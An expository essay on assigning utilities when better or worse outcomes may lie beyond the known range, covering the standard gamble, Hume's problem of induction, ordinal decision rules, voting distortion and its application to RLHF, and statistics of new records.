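# Putting outcomes on a fixed utility scale when better or worse ones may lie ahead

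## Utility scales, their end points and the problem of induction

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose, given what they believe and want. One of its main tools is the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, meaning the complete result of a choice, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A common convention sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. But whoever builds the scale has encountered only some of the outcomes that may occur. An outcome worse than any so far would need a number below 0, and one better than any so far would need a number above 1. Whether past outcomes give any reason to rule out such cases is a version of David Hume's problem of induction.

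### Order and magnitude

At a minimum, a utility function ranks outcomes from worse to better. Suppose a traveller remembers three holidays especially well: her worst, a week of food poisoning in a bad hotel; a quiet week at the coast; and her best, a walking tour in the mountains. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 record that order, as do 1, 2 and 1,000 or any other numbers that increase from worst to best. Such numbers are called ordinal utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), ordinal utilities exist for a finite list of options exactly when the person can compare any two options and her comparisons never run in a circle.

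Knowing the order of outcomes is not enough once chance is involved. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. This average is meaningless if the utilities are ordinal, because different numbers can represent the same order and give different results. In the encyclopedia's example, one lottery has even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second lottery look better.

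Comparing lotteries requires cardinal utilities, whose differences are meaningful as well as their order. With them, the traveller can say that the coast is closer in utility to the mountains than to the hotel, and by how much.

### The standard gamble

Strength of preference is hard to observe directly. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to measure it by the risks a person will accept. The method built on their idea, the standard gamble, compares getting a given outcome for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. It finds the chance of the best outcome that makes the two options equally good.

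Suppose a traveller's utility scale puts the hotel at 0 and the mountains at 1. A questioner offers her a choice between the coast for certain and a lottery with a 50% chance of the mountains and a 50% chance of the hotel. She takes the coast, so the questioner raises the chance of the mountains, as the textbook chapter *Utilities* prescribes. At 70% she takes the lottery, so the questioner lowers the chance, and at 60% she is indifferent between the lottery and the coast. The expected utility of that lottery is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the coast also gets 0.6.

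The figure measures how she weighs a certain outcome against a gamble between two particular end points. It does not mean that the coast was 60% as pleasant as the mountains. *Pinpointing Utility*, an online essay on what these numbers are, says that they can only be compared with one another or averaged over probabilities.

The outcomes at 0 and 1 are the anchors of the scale, and their numbers come from a decision, with no measurement behind them. Multiply every utility by 50 and add 20, and the three holidays stand at 20, 50 and 70. In general one may replace each utility u by a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b any number at all. A lottery with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on then has the expected utility

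p₁(a·u₁ + b) + p₂(a·u₂ + b) + … = a(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …) + b,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every lottery's value moves by the same rule, so their ranking stays put. This operation is rescaling. It preserves the ratio between differences: the coast lies (50 − 20)/(70 − 20) = 0.6 of the way up, as before. Thermometers offer the familiar parallel, since Celsius and Fahrenheit disagree about the zero and about the size of a degree without ever disagreeing about which of two rooms is warmer.

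A utility scale can also use anchors other than the worst and best outcomes. *Pinpointing Utility* sets zero at a normal day and takes as its unit the improvement that a tasty sandwich makes to that day. On this scale, a day spent as a whale, thanks to a wizard, has a utility of 500, so the essay's imagined chooser would give up a guaranteed sandwich for a 1 in 500 chance of the whale day. Elsewhere the essay assigns three hellish options utilities of 0, about 0.999 and 1, from worst to least bad, so a utility of 1 doesn't show that an outcome is good. Two people can even agree on every ranking and every point of indifference while, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other.

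Utility theory does not require 0 to mark the worst outcome and 1 the best. People add that rule because they want every utility to stay between 0 and 1.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The standard gamble takes it for granted that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives this from four conditions, or axioms, on her preferences:

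- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when one mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

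Lotteries can be formed from a finite set of outcomes, and their prizes can be further lotteries. An agent's preferences over all such lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if she ranks them by their expected utility under some utility function on the outcomes. This function is unique except for rescaling.

The proof is nearly the standard gamble in symbols. We rank the outcomes and give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For each outcome, the questioner looks for a gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good. Continuity guarantees that one exists, and its chance q of the best outcome becomes the utility of the outcome it matches. Independence then lets us swap any prize in a lottery for its matching gamble. Suppose the traveller holds a lottery with a 50% chance of the coast, 20% of the mountains and 30% of the hotel. If we swap the coast for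 its matching gamble, which gives a 60% chance of the mountains and otherwise the hotel, her total chance of the mountains is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5, and she gets the hotel otherwise. She should therefore be indifferent between her original lottery and a fair coin toss between the mountains and the hotel. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and a lottery with a larger chance is better.

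Philosophers have disputed both of the last two axioms. Continuity implies that a gamble between winning ten dollars and dying is worth taking if death is unlikely enough, but many people say they would refuse any such gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, despite the small risk of being killed. If someone really does believe that nothing could compensate for an outcome, no finite number can place that outcome on a scale with ordinary gains and losses.

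The standard case against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many take the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires that 0.34·u($2,400) exceed 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utilities fit both. A standard gamble would still produce a number for a person who chooses like this, but the number would be a poor guide to her choices between lotteries with a different structure.

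### What the list leaves out

The practical method for building a utility scale is to list every outcome, find the worst and the best, and run a standard gamble for each of the rest. A single pass through the list finds the worst and the best, but only among the outcomes somebody has already written down. Some outcomes are left off because they look too good to be true or are too strange for anyone to have thought of, and the best option open to a person may well be among them.

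The traveller's answers do not show whether her list has such a gap. Her 0.6 is a sound measurement of the coast against the hotel and the mountains, however many holidays she has failed to imagine. The list has to be complete only for the further claim that no holiday lies above 1 or below 0.

The utility of an outcome generally cannot be calculated from the utilities of a few simple ingredients, because a utility belongs to a whole outcome. *Pinpointing Utility* gives the example of a sunny day and a good sandwich. Having both may not be worth the sum of what each adds to a normal day. The values add up only under special conditions, such as when the person is not close to having had enough. An unlisted outcome, even one made entirely of familiar parts, therefore has no utility on the scale until somebody judges it as a whole or assumes how its parts combine.

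Most people won't sit through a gamble for each of several thousand outcomes, so researchers often use preference learning instead, which estimates a ranking or a utility function from choices, comparisons or ratings. A typical method shows people pairs of outcomes, records which of each pair they prefer, and looks for the utilities that make the recorded answers most likely, allowing for some careless ones. If the method also uses a description of each outcome, it can assign utilities to outcomes that nobody compared, which is an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

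### Hume's problem

Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies a step of that kind. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he divides everything that people can reason about into relations of ideas, such as the fact that three times five is half of thirty, and matters of fact. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument that follows. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. This expectation rests on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already relies on the future conforming to the past, which makes the argument circular. Hume accepted that people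 draw such inferences and attributed them to custom, a habit of mind. Philosophers still disagree about whether any of the many replies to him succeeds.

"Every holiday so far has fallen between the hotel and the mountains, so the next one will" has the same form as Hume's inference about bread. The sum that gives 0.6 is a relation of ideas, which no future holiday can refute, but the claim that nothing lies beyond the anchors is a matter of fact. A traveller who defends that claim by pointing out that her scale has worked for thirty years is relying on the very assumption in dispute. Hume's reasoning applies equally if she has had a new best holiday every few years and expects another. Anyone who predicts whether the old range will hold must assume something about how the future resembles the past.

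### Three unknowns

Someone who wonders what lies beyond the anchors may not know which outcomes can occur, how likely the extreme ones are, or how much they would be worth to her. She can know any one of these without knowing another.

Decision theorists call ignorance of which outcomes can occur "unawareness". Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known account of choice without given probabilities, starts from a fixed set of outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one may take this set to contain everything logically possible, everything the modeller recognises, or everything the person choosing recognises, and that the last fits best if the theory is to describe her own reasoning. She can take account of gaps in her list only if she suspects there are some, for example by reserving some probability for "a holiday better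 than any I have thought of" without being able to describe one.

An extreme outcome can be easy to imagine but its likelihood hard to judge. The traveller can picture a shipwreck and has no doubt that it would be worse than the hotel. Because none of her own holidays has included a shipwreck, she can infer that wrecks are not common on holidays like hers, but very little beyond that. She has no cases to count for possibilities that she cannot even describe. The economists Grant and Quiggin, in 2013 work reported in the encyclopedia, suggest that people judge these by induction from earlier occasions when something happened that they had not thought of. This is sensible, but it is open to Hume's objection that justifying induction by past experience is circular.

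Now suppose she holds one of the 500 tickets in a raffle for a polar voyage. She knows that she could win and knows the exact probability, but she has never been anywhere colder than the mountains. A questioner can still reverse the standard gamble and ask what chance of the voyage, with the hotel as the alternative, would be as good as the mountain tour for certain. If she says 50%, the voyage has a utility of 2, since 0.5 × 2 = 1; if she says 80%, it has a utility of 1.25. Both answers are coherent, and she has little basis for choosing between them.

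The traveller relies on her imagination. Elsewhere in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748, in the 1910 edition), Hume remarks that feeling the pain of excessive heat differs considerably from remembering or anticipating it. On his account, as Henderson describes it, simple ideas are copies of past sensations, and the mind combines them into complex ideas. The traveller can imagine a polar voyage by combining the cold, the sea and the boredom that she already knows, and the utility she reports is for this imagined voyage. The 500 for a day as a whale also rates an imagined experience, since the person who gave it has presumably never been a whale.

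Expected utility multiplies chance by worth, so a mistake about either can equally mislead someone who holds a raffle ticket for a voyage. If she overestimates by a factor of two how much better the voyage would be than staying at home, her one ticket will look as attractive as two should. She could discover a mistake about the chance by counting the tickets in the drum, but she might not discover a mistake about the worth until she was on the ship.

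## Deciding whether a ranking is enough

The traveller with the raffle ticket may be sure that the polar voyage would be better than her mountain tour, even though she cannot say how much better. For some choices, that ranking is all she needs. A ranking is enough if the choice would stay the same no matter what other numbers replaced the utilities, as long as they kept the outcomes in the same order.

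The replacement applies a strictly increasing function to every utility. This function could rescale the utilities, square them if none is negative, or stretch one part of the scale and squeeze the rest.

A choice that passes the test cannot depend on where the scale ends. If the voyage beats the mountains, the traveller can give the voyage a 1 and move the mountains down to 0.9 or 0.61, or she can leave the mountains at 1 and give the voyage 2 or 2,000. All these numbers keep the same order, so they lead to the same choice. Passing the test doesn't complete her list, though, so she still has to know where the voyage ranks and which of her options might lead to it.

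### Choices that a ranking settles

The easiest case is choice under certainty, where each option leads to one known outcome and a person can take the option whose outcome ranks highest. If she discovers a new outcome, she only has to place it in the order. Ten comparisons are enough to place it among a thousand others if each comparison halves the part of the list that remains. If the new outcome beats her old favourite, the margin doesn't matter. If the new outcome is a voyage that costs £3,000 more, she has to rank "the voyage, and £3,000 poorer". A ranking can also guide someone who meets her options one at a time and cannot go back, though she then needs a rule for when to stop.

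A ranking settles some choices between lotteries too. One lottery has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every outcome, it offers at least as high a chance of that outcome or something better, and for some outcome a higher chance. Suppose that two agencies sell mystery holidays:

| Agency | Hotel | Coast | Mountains | Coast or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
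| South | 20% | 50% | 30% | 80% |

North offers the higher chance of the coast or better (90% against 80%) and the higher chance of the mountains (50% against 30%), so it dominates South. Its advantage in expected utility is

0.1 × [u(coast) − u(hotel)] + 0.2 × [u(mountains) − u(coast)].

Both brackets are positive for any utilities that follow the traveller's ranking, so everyone who shares that ranking and maximises expected utility will prefer North. Only the size of the advantage depends on the numbers. It is 0.14 on her own scale of 0, 0.6 and 1, and would be larger if the hotel had been far worse.

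Dominance takes account of every outcome and probability, but it leaves many pairs of lotteries undecided. Adding an unlikely outcome at either end of the list can also remove it. Suppose North's holidays carry a one in a million risk of shipwreck, which is worse than the hotel, and South's carry none. North no longer dominates, however small the risk, and the traveller has to decide how bad a shipwreck would be. If both agencies carry the same risk and otherwise keep the proportions in the table, North dominates again and she doesn't need to answer that question.

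Someone who wants to compare every pair of lotteries using only the ranking can use maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The traveller would then take the coast over any lottery that might land her in the hotel, even if it gave her a 999,999 in a million chance of the mountains. She would be ignoring all the probabilities and every outcome except the worst.

Maximin violates the continuity axiom. The coast ranks between the hotel and the mountains, but no lottery over those two is exactly as good as the coast, since any chance of the hotel makes the lottery as bad as the hotel. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* describes a version in which the chooser breaks ties by comparing the probabilities of the worst outcomes, and adds that many authors have thought it a rational way to decide despite the axioms it violates.

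The tie-break matters a good deal to anyone who suspects her list is incomplete. Once the traveller admits that any holiday might end in her death, all her options have the same worst outcome, and she can't use plain maximin to choose between them. With the tie-break, she must minimize her probability of death, whatever else she gives up.

### Choosing by a quantile

In 1988 the economist Charles Manski proposed a less pessimistic rule, in which the chooser fixes a number τ between 0 and 1 in advance and takes the lottery with the best τ-quantile. A lottery's τ-quantile is the worst outcome for which the chance of getting that outcome or a worse one is at least τ. At τ = 0.5 this is the median. Changing the utility numbers without changing their order leaves each quantile at the same outcome, so a ranking is enough for this rule.

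Manski's rule also lets the chooser express her attitude to risk without a utility curve. If the traveller maximises the τ-quantile, she will choose a gamble between the mountains and the hotel over the certainty of the coast whenever the chance of the hotel is below τ. The higher her τ, the more risk she accepts. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025), which applies the idea to the US central bank, concludes that τ itself can serve as the index of risk attitude.

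*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) points out another advantage of the quantile rule when the ends of the scale are unknown. A quantile always exists, but expected utility may not if utilities have no limit and their distribution has a heavy tail, so that rare and very large values contribute much of the average. Like expected utility, the rule has a foundation in choices. *Multiple Adjusted Quantiles* (2023) credits Marzena Rostek's 2010 work with deriving both a person's probabilities and their utility index from their choices.

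The drawback is that the chooser ignores everything about a lottery except one quantile. North and South both have the coast as their median, so a median maximiser is indifferent between them, even though North dominates South. At τ = 0.6 she would no longer be indifferent, because North's quantile is then the mountains.

The weakness is more serious when one possible outcome is a rare catastrophe. Suppose that a ferry takes the traveller to the mountains 99% of the time and sinks the other 1%, while a train takes her to the coast for certain. The ferry's median outcome is the mountains, so a median maximiser boards it. She would still board it if it sank 49% of the time. Her choice would also be the same whether a sinking meant wet luggage or the death of everyone on board, as long as she ranked it below the coast.

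If she lowers τ to 0.005, she takes the train, because the ferry's outcome at that quantile is now the sinking. But she would still choose a ferry that sinks four times in a thousand. For any τ above zero, a catastrophe that is improbable enough has no effect on her choice, and as τ approaches zero she ends up close to maximin. To pick a sensible τ she would have to consider how bad the catastrophe is, which is the judgement of size that the rule was supposed to let her avoid.

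Small risks also add up. If she crosses 70 times and each crossing carries an independent 1% risk of sinking, the chance of at least one sinking is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or slightly over 50%. A median maximiser who decides about each crossing separately will accept them all. If she had to decide on the whole series at once, the median outcome would include a sinking, and she might well refuse.

With the hotel at 0, the coast at 0.6, the mountains at 1 and the sinking at −w, an expected-utility maximiser, by contrast, boards if 0.99 − 0.01w is greater than 0.6, that is, if w is less than 39. She has to judge whether drowning is more than 39 times as far below the hotel as the mountains are above it. That is a horrible question, and she has no experience to draw on, but her choice ought to depend on the answer.

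### Where magnitudes decide

A much less extreme choice also fails the test. Suppose the traveller can have the coast for certain or a 50–50 gamble between the hotel and the mountains. With utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1, the coast wins by 0.6 to 0.5. Squaring these utilities gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which preserves the ranking, but the gamble now wins by 0.5 to 0.36. The choice depends on whether the coast's utility is above or below the midpoint of the other two, and the ranking shows only that it is somewhere between them. *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty* (2009) attributes the general failure to Jensen's inequality, by which applying a strictly convex function such as squaring to differing numbers and then averaging gives a higher result than averaging first and then applying the function.

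Even here, the unknown ends of the scale cause a problem only if one of the options can lead to them. Discovering the voyage gives the traveller no reason to reconsider her choice between the coast and the old gamble, since neither leads to a voyage. She may have to rescale her utilities, but that doesn't change any choice. The raffle ticket is different because it can lead to one of the unknown ends.

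Trade-offs between criteria raise the same difficulty even when no chance is involved. Suppose one guesthouse has the better view and another has the better food. The two rankings would settle the choice if one guesthouse were at least as good on both criteria and better on one, but here they conflict. Scoring the better guesthouse 2 and the worse one 1 on each criterion gives a tie at 3 points each, but changing the 2 to a 10 on just one criterion would break the tie without changing either ranking. The traveller could decide that view always comes first and food only breaks ties. This passes the test, but it means she would accept inedible food for a slightly better view. She could also rank the two guesthouses as wholes, but then she has already made the trade-off.

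Three friends are choosing a holiday together. Two of them prefer the coast to the mountains by 0.1 each, and the third prefers the mountains by 0.9. The mountains have the higher total, although most of the friends prefer the coast. If the third friend preferred the mountains by only 0.1, each friend's ranking would be the same, but the coast would have the higher total.

Adding utilities across people requires a common unit as well as cardinal utility. Multiplying one friend's utilities by 20 changes none of the choices she would make on her own, but her utilities may then outweigh the other two friends' in the sum. One reason to normalise utilities across people is to supply a common unit.

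### What rankings lose in an election

Elections face this last problem on a large scale, since voters may care to very different degrees and most ballots don't record how much. *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced a way to measure the resulting loss. Each voter has a utility for every candidate but submits only a ranking. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's, over all utilities that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 3 means that voters may get only a third of the utility they could have had. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) describes how the measure has since been applied to committees, public budgets and matching.

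If utilities can take any non-negative values, a rule that picks a single winner from rankings without using chance has no finite distortion. Suppose one voter ranks X above Y and another ranks Y above X. Whichever candidate the rule picks, the winner's supporter may value that candidate at only 1, while the other voter values the loser at 1,000 or a million. If the winner is instead drawn at random from m equally likely candidates, the best one has a 1/m chance of winning, so the expected total utility is at least 1/m of the best possible.

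Researchers usually avoid the infinite case by assuming that each voter's utilities are normalised to add up to 1. The plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first places, then has a distortion of at most m². The winner comes first for at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them gives the winner a utility of at least 1/m, so with n voters the winner's total is at least n/m², while no candidate's total can exceed n. Under range normalisation, where each voter's worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, each of the winner's supporters contributes 1, so the same argument gives a limit of m.

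When utilities add up to 1, no rule that names a single winner from rankings can guarantee distortion below the order of m², and plurality achieves this bound. Alipour and Goyal (2026) point out in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that this is awkward, because plurality discards most of each ranking and is vulnerable to spoilers, while more respected rules have unbounded distortion. One is the Borda rule, which with four candidates gives 3 points for first place down to 0 for last. Suppose half the voters rank the candidates X, Z, W, Y and the other half rank them Y, Z, W, X. Z wins with an average of 2 points, against 1.5 for X and Y and 1 for W, but Z is worth nothing to anyone if voters care only about their first choice.

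In *Optimal social choice functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) looked for the rules that minimize distortion, including rules that pick the winner at random with probabilities that depend on the ballots. A computer can run the best of these random rules in a reasonable time, but with m candidates, none of them can bring the worst-case distortion below the order of √m. For 100 candidates, ignoring constants, that is 10, compared with 10,000 for the best rule that doesn't use chance.

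These are worst cases, and an actual electorate may lose far less. The guarantees also assume that everyone's utilities add up to 1, or that they all run from 0 to 1, and therefore that no voter has much more at stake than another. If one candidate would ruin a few voters and only irritate the rest, the normalised total leaves out most of the harm, and the bound applies only to that total.

### When people make mistakes

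Classical distortion theory assumes that voters report their order of preference without error. In practice, people comparing two options sometimes pick the one they like less, and they do so more often when their preference is weak. These errors are useful because their frequency indicates how strong the preference is.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied this idea to the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program fits a score to each answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely without moving the model too far from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues assume that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers answer x to answer y with probability

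1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(x) − u(y)])).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into utilities. β measures how reliably people pick the answer they like better. If a user would pick their best possible answer over their worst 99% of the time, β is about 4.6.

Even with unlimited data, some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. To see why, suppose that 2.3% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining users give the special answer 0 and the others 0.01. With β at 4.6, the strong preferences of the few and the faint preferences of the many cancel out, and the special answer wins half of its comparisons. So does every other answer. No method can pick the special one out, yet its average utility is about 0.023 and that of the others less than 0.01. In general, Gölz and colleagues prove that with many possible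 answers no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves exactly this bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no permitted rival mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF does worse. If nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, RLHF chooses the Borda winner. Alipour and Goyal have since shown that the Borda winner's distortion is at most twice the bound above, or about 4.7. They also found that errors reverse the classical comparison of voting rules. With errors, Borda's distortion no longer depends on the number of candidates, whereas plurality's still can.

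Gölz and colleagues constructed cases in which the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β under the usual restriction on how far the model may move. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. The exponential cases rely on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model tends to give, and nobody has yet worked out how badly RLHF can do without that mismatch.

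All these figures depend on β, and β depends on the range of utilities. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that as β grows, comparisons follow the true order more reliably, until they no longer show how strongly anyone feels. Widening the range has the same effect. If the answers can differ by twice as much as the researchers assumed, with the same amount of error for a given difference, rescaling the utilities to the interval from 0 to 1 doubles β, and the best possible guarantee worsens from 2.34 to about 4.6. Underestimating the range therefore makes the guarantee look better than it is.

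*The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows one way these losses can arise. In a simple model with normally distributed data, RLHF recovers a weighted average of users' utilities instead of the true average. The weights follow the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which flattens as differences grow, so the people with the strongest preferences count for less. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the result with held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under their own method, which can serve different coffees to different groups. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst cases, but a choice among four coffees is unlikely to include a very bad outcome.

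Asking each person more than once would help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to rank language models by average utility when the same user can compare the same two models on the same task repeatedly. The number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between the averages of any two models. However, the proof assumes that repeated answers are independent, and a person who remembers her last answer will probably repeat it. Existing data also contain little repetition. In one large collection of votes from January 2024, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

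### One person's trade-offs

A ranking can leave out how much better one option is than another, even when only one person's preferences count. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer choosing between two language models. On one prompt, model A avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. On two others, model B has slightly better style, worth 0.2 each time. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall because model B's advantages total only 0.4.

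They give a short proof that no method can always find the preferred model from such data. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter. Their comparisons are then identical, so any method must recommend the same model to both. If model A is better on one prompt and model B on another, one of the developers may get the wrong model. The argument doesn't apply when one model is at least as good on every prompt, but real training involves trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without fitting separate scores first, the model got worse on 27% of them.

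Counting errors does little to show how large an improvement is. The Bradley–Terry model would treat removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing harmful medical advice as equally large improvements, because nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both cases. A developer could avoid the problem by having people rank whole models, but Whitfill and Slocum think comparing two models properly might take one person weeks.

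They instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. In a small test with 401 judgements, labellers also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts of money favoured the model they preferred 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for training on comparisons alone. In a larger test on a seven-billion-parameter language model, the money-trained version won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4, and the comparison-trained version won 3.8%. The two versions preferred the right answer about equally often on unseen pairs, but the money-trained one did better on pairs for which labellers would have paid more and worse on pairs that differed only in style.

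The method makes assumptions of its own. The labellers named sums without having to pay them. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which treats all labellers as caring equally about the answers they saw. They also assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same, however much a person has spent. This is plausible for a few cents' worth of better style, but paying a sum large enough to match the harm of a fatal medical error could leave a person so poor that an extra dollar would be worth more to them.

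## Judging how far outcomes may run beyond the record

When a choice depends on magnitudes and an option could lead past the end of the scale, the person choosing needs some idea of how far past it outcomes might fall. She can use a record of earlier outcomes to work out how often to expect a new best or worst, but she needs further assumptions to work out how far beyond the old one it will be. Two people with the same record can reasonably make different assumptions.

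### How often a new best arrives

Suppose the traveller has taken 99 holidays, no two equally good, and is about to take her hundredth. If the order in which holidays arrive carries no information, every ordering of the hundred is equally likely. Statisticians call such outcomes exchangeable. The best holiday is then equally likely to be any of the hundred, so the chance that it is the last is 1/100. In general, the next outcome beats all n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1).

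By the same reasoning, the best of n past and m future outcomes is equally likely to be in any of the n + m positions. Because m of these are in the future, the chance that at least one future outcome beats the whole record is m/(n + m). If the traveller takes another 99 holidays, the chance that at least one is better than all of her first 99 is 99/198, or one half.

The same figures hold for a new worst holiday at the other end of her scale. Both anchors will still be the extremes after the next 99 holidays only if the best and the worst of all 198 are among the first 99. The probability that the best is among them is 99/198. Given that, the probability that the worst is too is 98/197, so the probability of both is about 0.25. There is therefore about a three in four chance that at least one of the next 99 outcomes will fall outside a scale that runs from the worst to the best of the first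 99.

New bests become rarer as the record grows. Over 99 holidays, the traveller should expect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/99, or about 5.2, new bests, counting the first holiday as one. After n holidays, the chance that none of the next m is a new best is n/(n + m). This chance falls so slowly as m grows that the average wait for a new best is infinite, although half of all waits end within n holidays.

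These results require exchangeability but no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A traveller who gets better at choosing holidays will have new bests more often than the formula gives, and one who started with the places she most wanted to see will have them less often. Ties matter less, because they can only lower the chance of a new best. For example, if a traveller rates holidays out of ten and has already given a 10, no later holiday can beat it.

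A long record is little help once the process behind it has changed. The climate economist Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, points out that ice cores show carbon dioxide staying between roughly 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years before industrialization, and that it had reached 385 by the time he wrote. Anyone who treated the next reading as exchangeable with the earlier ones would have thought a figure above 280 extremely unlikely. Exchangeability assumes that the future will resemble the past, so Hume's objection to that assumption fully applies.

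### How far it goes

The derivation used only the order of the outcomes. Squaring or stretching the utilities leaves every record probability unchanged, so these probabilities contain no information about the size of the next improvement.

To compare sizes, suppose that each holiday is an independent draw from one distribution, that utilities run upwards from the hotel at 0, and that M is the best so far. Three distributions agree about how often M will fall and disagree about what happens then:

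| Distribution of outcomes | Chance that the next beats 99 earlier ones | Average excess over M when it does |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and a ceiling B | 1% | (B − M)/2 |
| Exponential with mean θ | 1% | θ |
| Pareto with tail index α above 1 | 1% | M/(α − 1) |

If outcomes follow a uniform distribution, the excess over the record M shrinks as M approaches the ceiling. If they follow an exponential distribution, the excess is the same whatever M is. If they follow a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, the excess grows in proportion to M.

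In a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^α, so once an outcome has passed M, the chance that it also passes x is (M/x)^α. Adding up these chances for all x above M gives an average excess of M/(α − 1), and so an average outcome of αM/(α − 1). This average is 3M for an index of 1.5, 11M for an index of 1.1, and infinite for an index of 1 or below. A traveller who put her best holiday at 1 would therefore expect the next holiday that beats it to score 3 if the index is 1.5 and 11 if it is 1.1.

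### A payoff that stays hidden

Collecting more data may not settle how far outcomes could run beyond the record, because a rare payoff can contribute a good deal to an average without ever having occurred. If any source of payoffs is given an added one-in-1,000 chance of a payoff 200 higher, its average rises by 200/1,000 = 0.2. The chance that 1,000 draws all miss the addition is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in those cases the record is the same as it would have been without the addition.

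A rarer, larger payoff is harder to detect. A one-in-a-million chance of a payoff 200,000 higher also adds 0.2 to the average, but it would not appear in 1,000 draws 99.9% of the time. The record does limit the chance of such an event, since anything with a probability above 0.3% would have appeared in 1,000 draws at least 95% of the time. But the contribution to the average is the chance multiplied by the size, and because the record doesn't limit the size, it doesn't limit the contribution either.

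Large losses can be missing from a record in the same way. A game might pay £1 in 9,999 rounds out of 10,000 and cost £9,999 in the other. Its average payoff is zero, but about 90% of people who play 1,000 rounds will win every round.

Bahadur and Savage (1956) turned this into a theorem in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Chen (2023) lists its conditions on the family of distributions that a statistician is willing to consider in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Each distribution has a finite mean, every number is the mean of at least one of them, and any mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose a test of the claim that the mean is zero wrongly rejects the claim at most 5% of the time, whichever member of the family is true. The theorem implies that the test also rejects the claim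 at most 5% of the time when the claim is false, however far the true mean is from zero, so the statistician would do as well to ignore the data and reject at random 5% of the time.

The proof generalises the hidden payoff. If a distribution's mean is not zero, we can make it zero by mixing in a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme outcome. If that chance is small enough, samples from the two distributions are almost always identical, so the test must reject about equally often for both. Chen notes that the same reasoning rules out any useful upper confidence bound on the mean of payoffs that cannot be negative, unless there are further restrictions.

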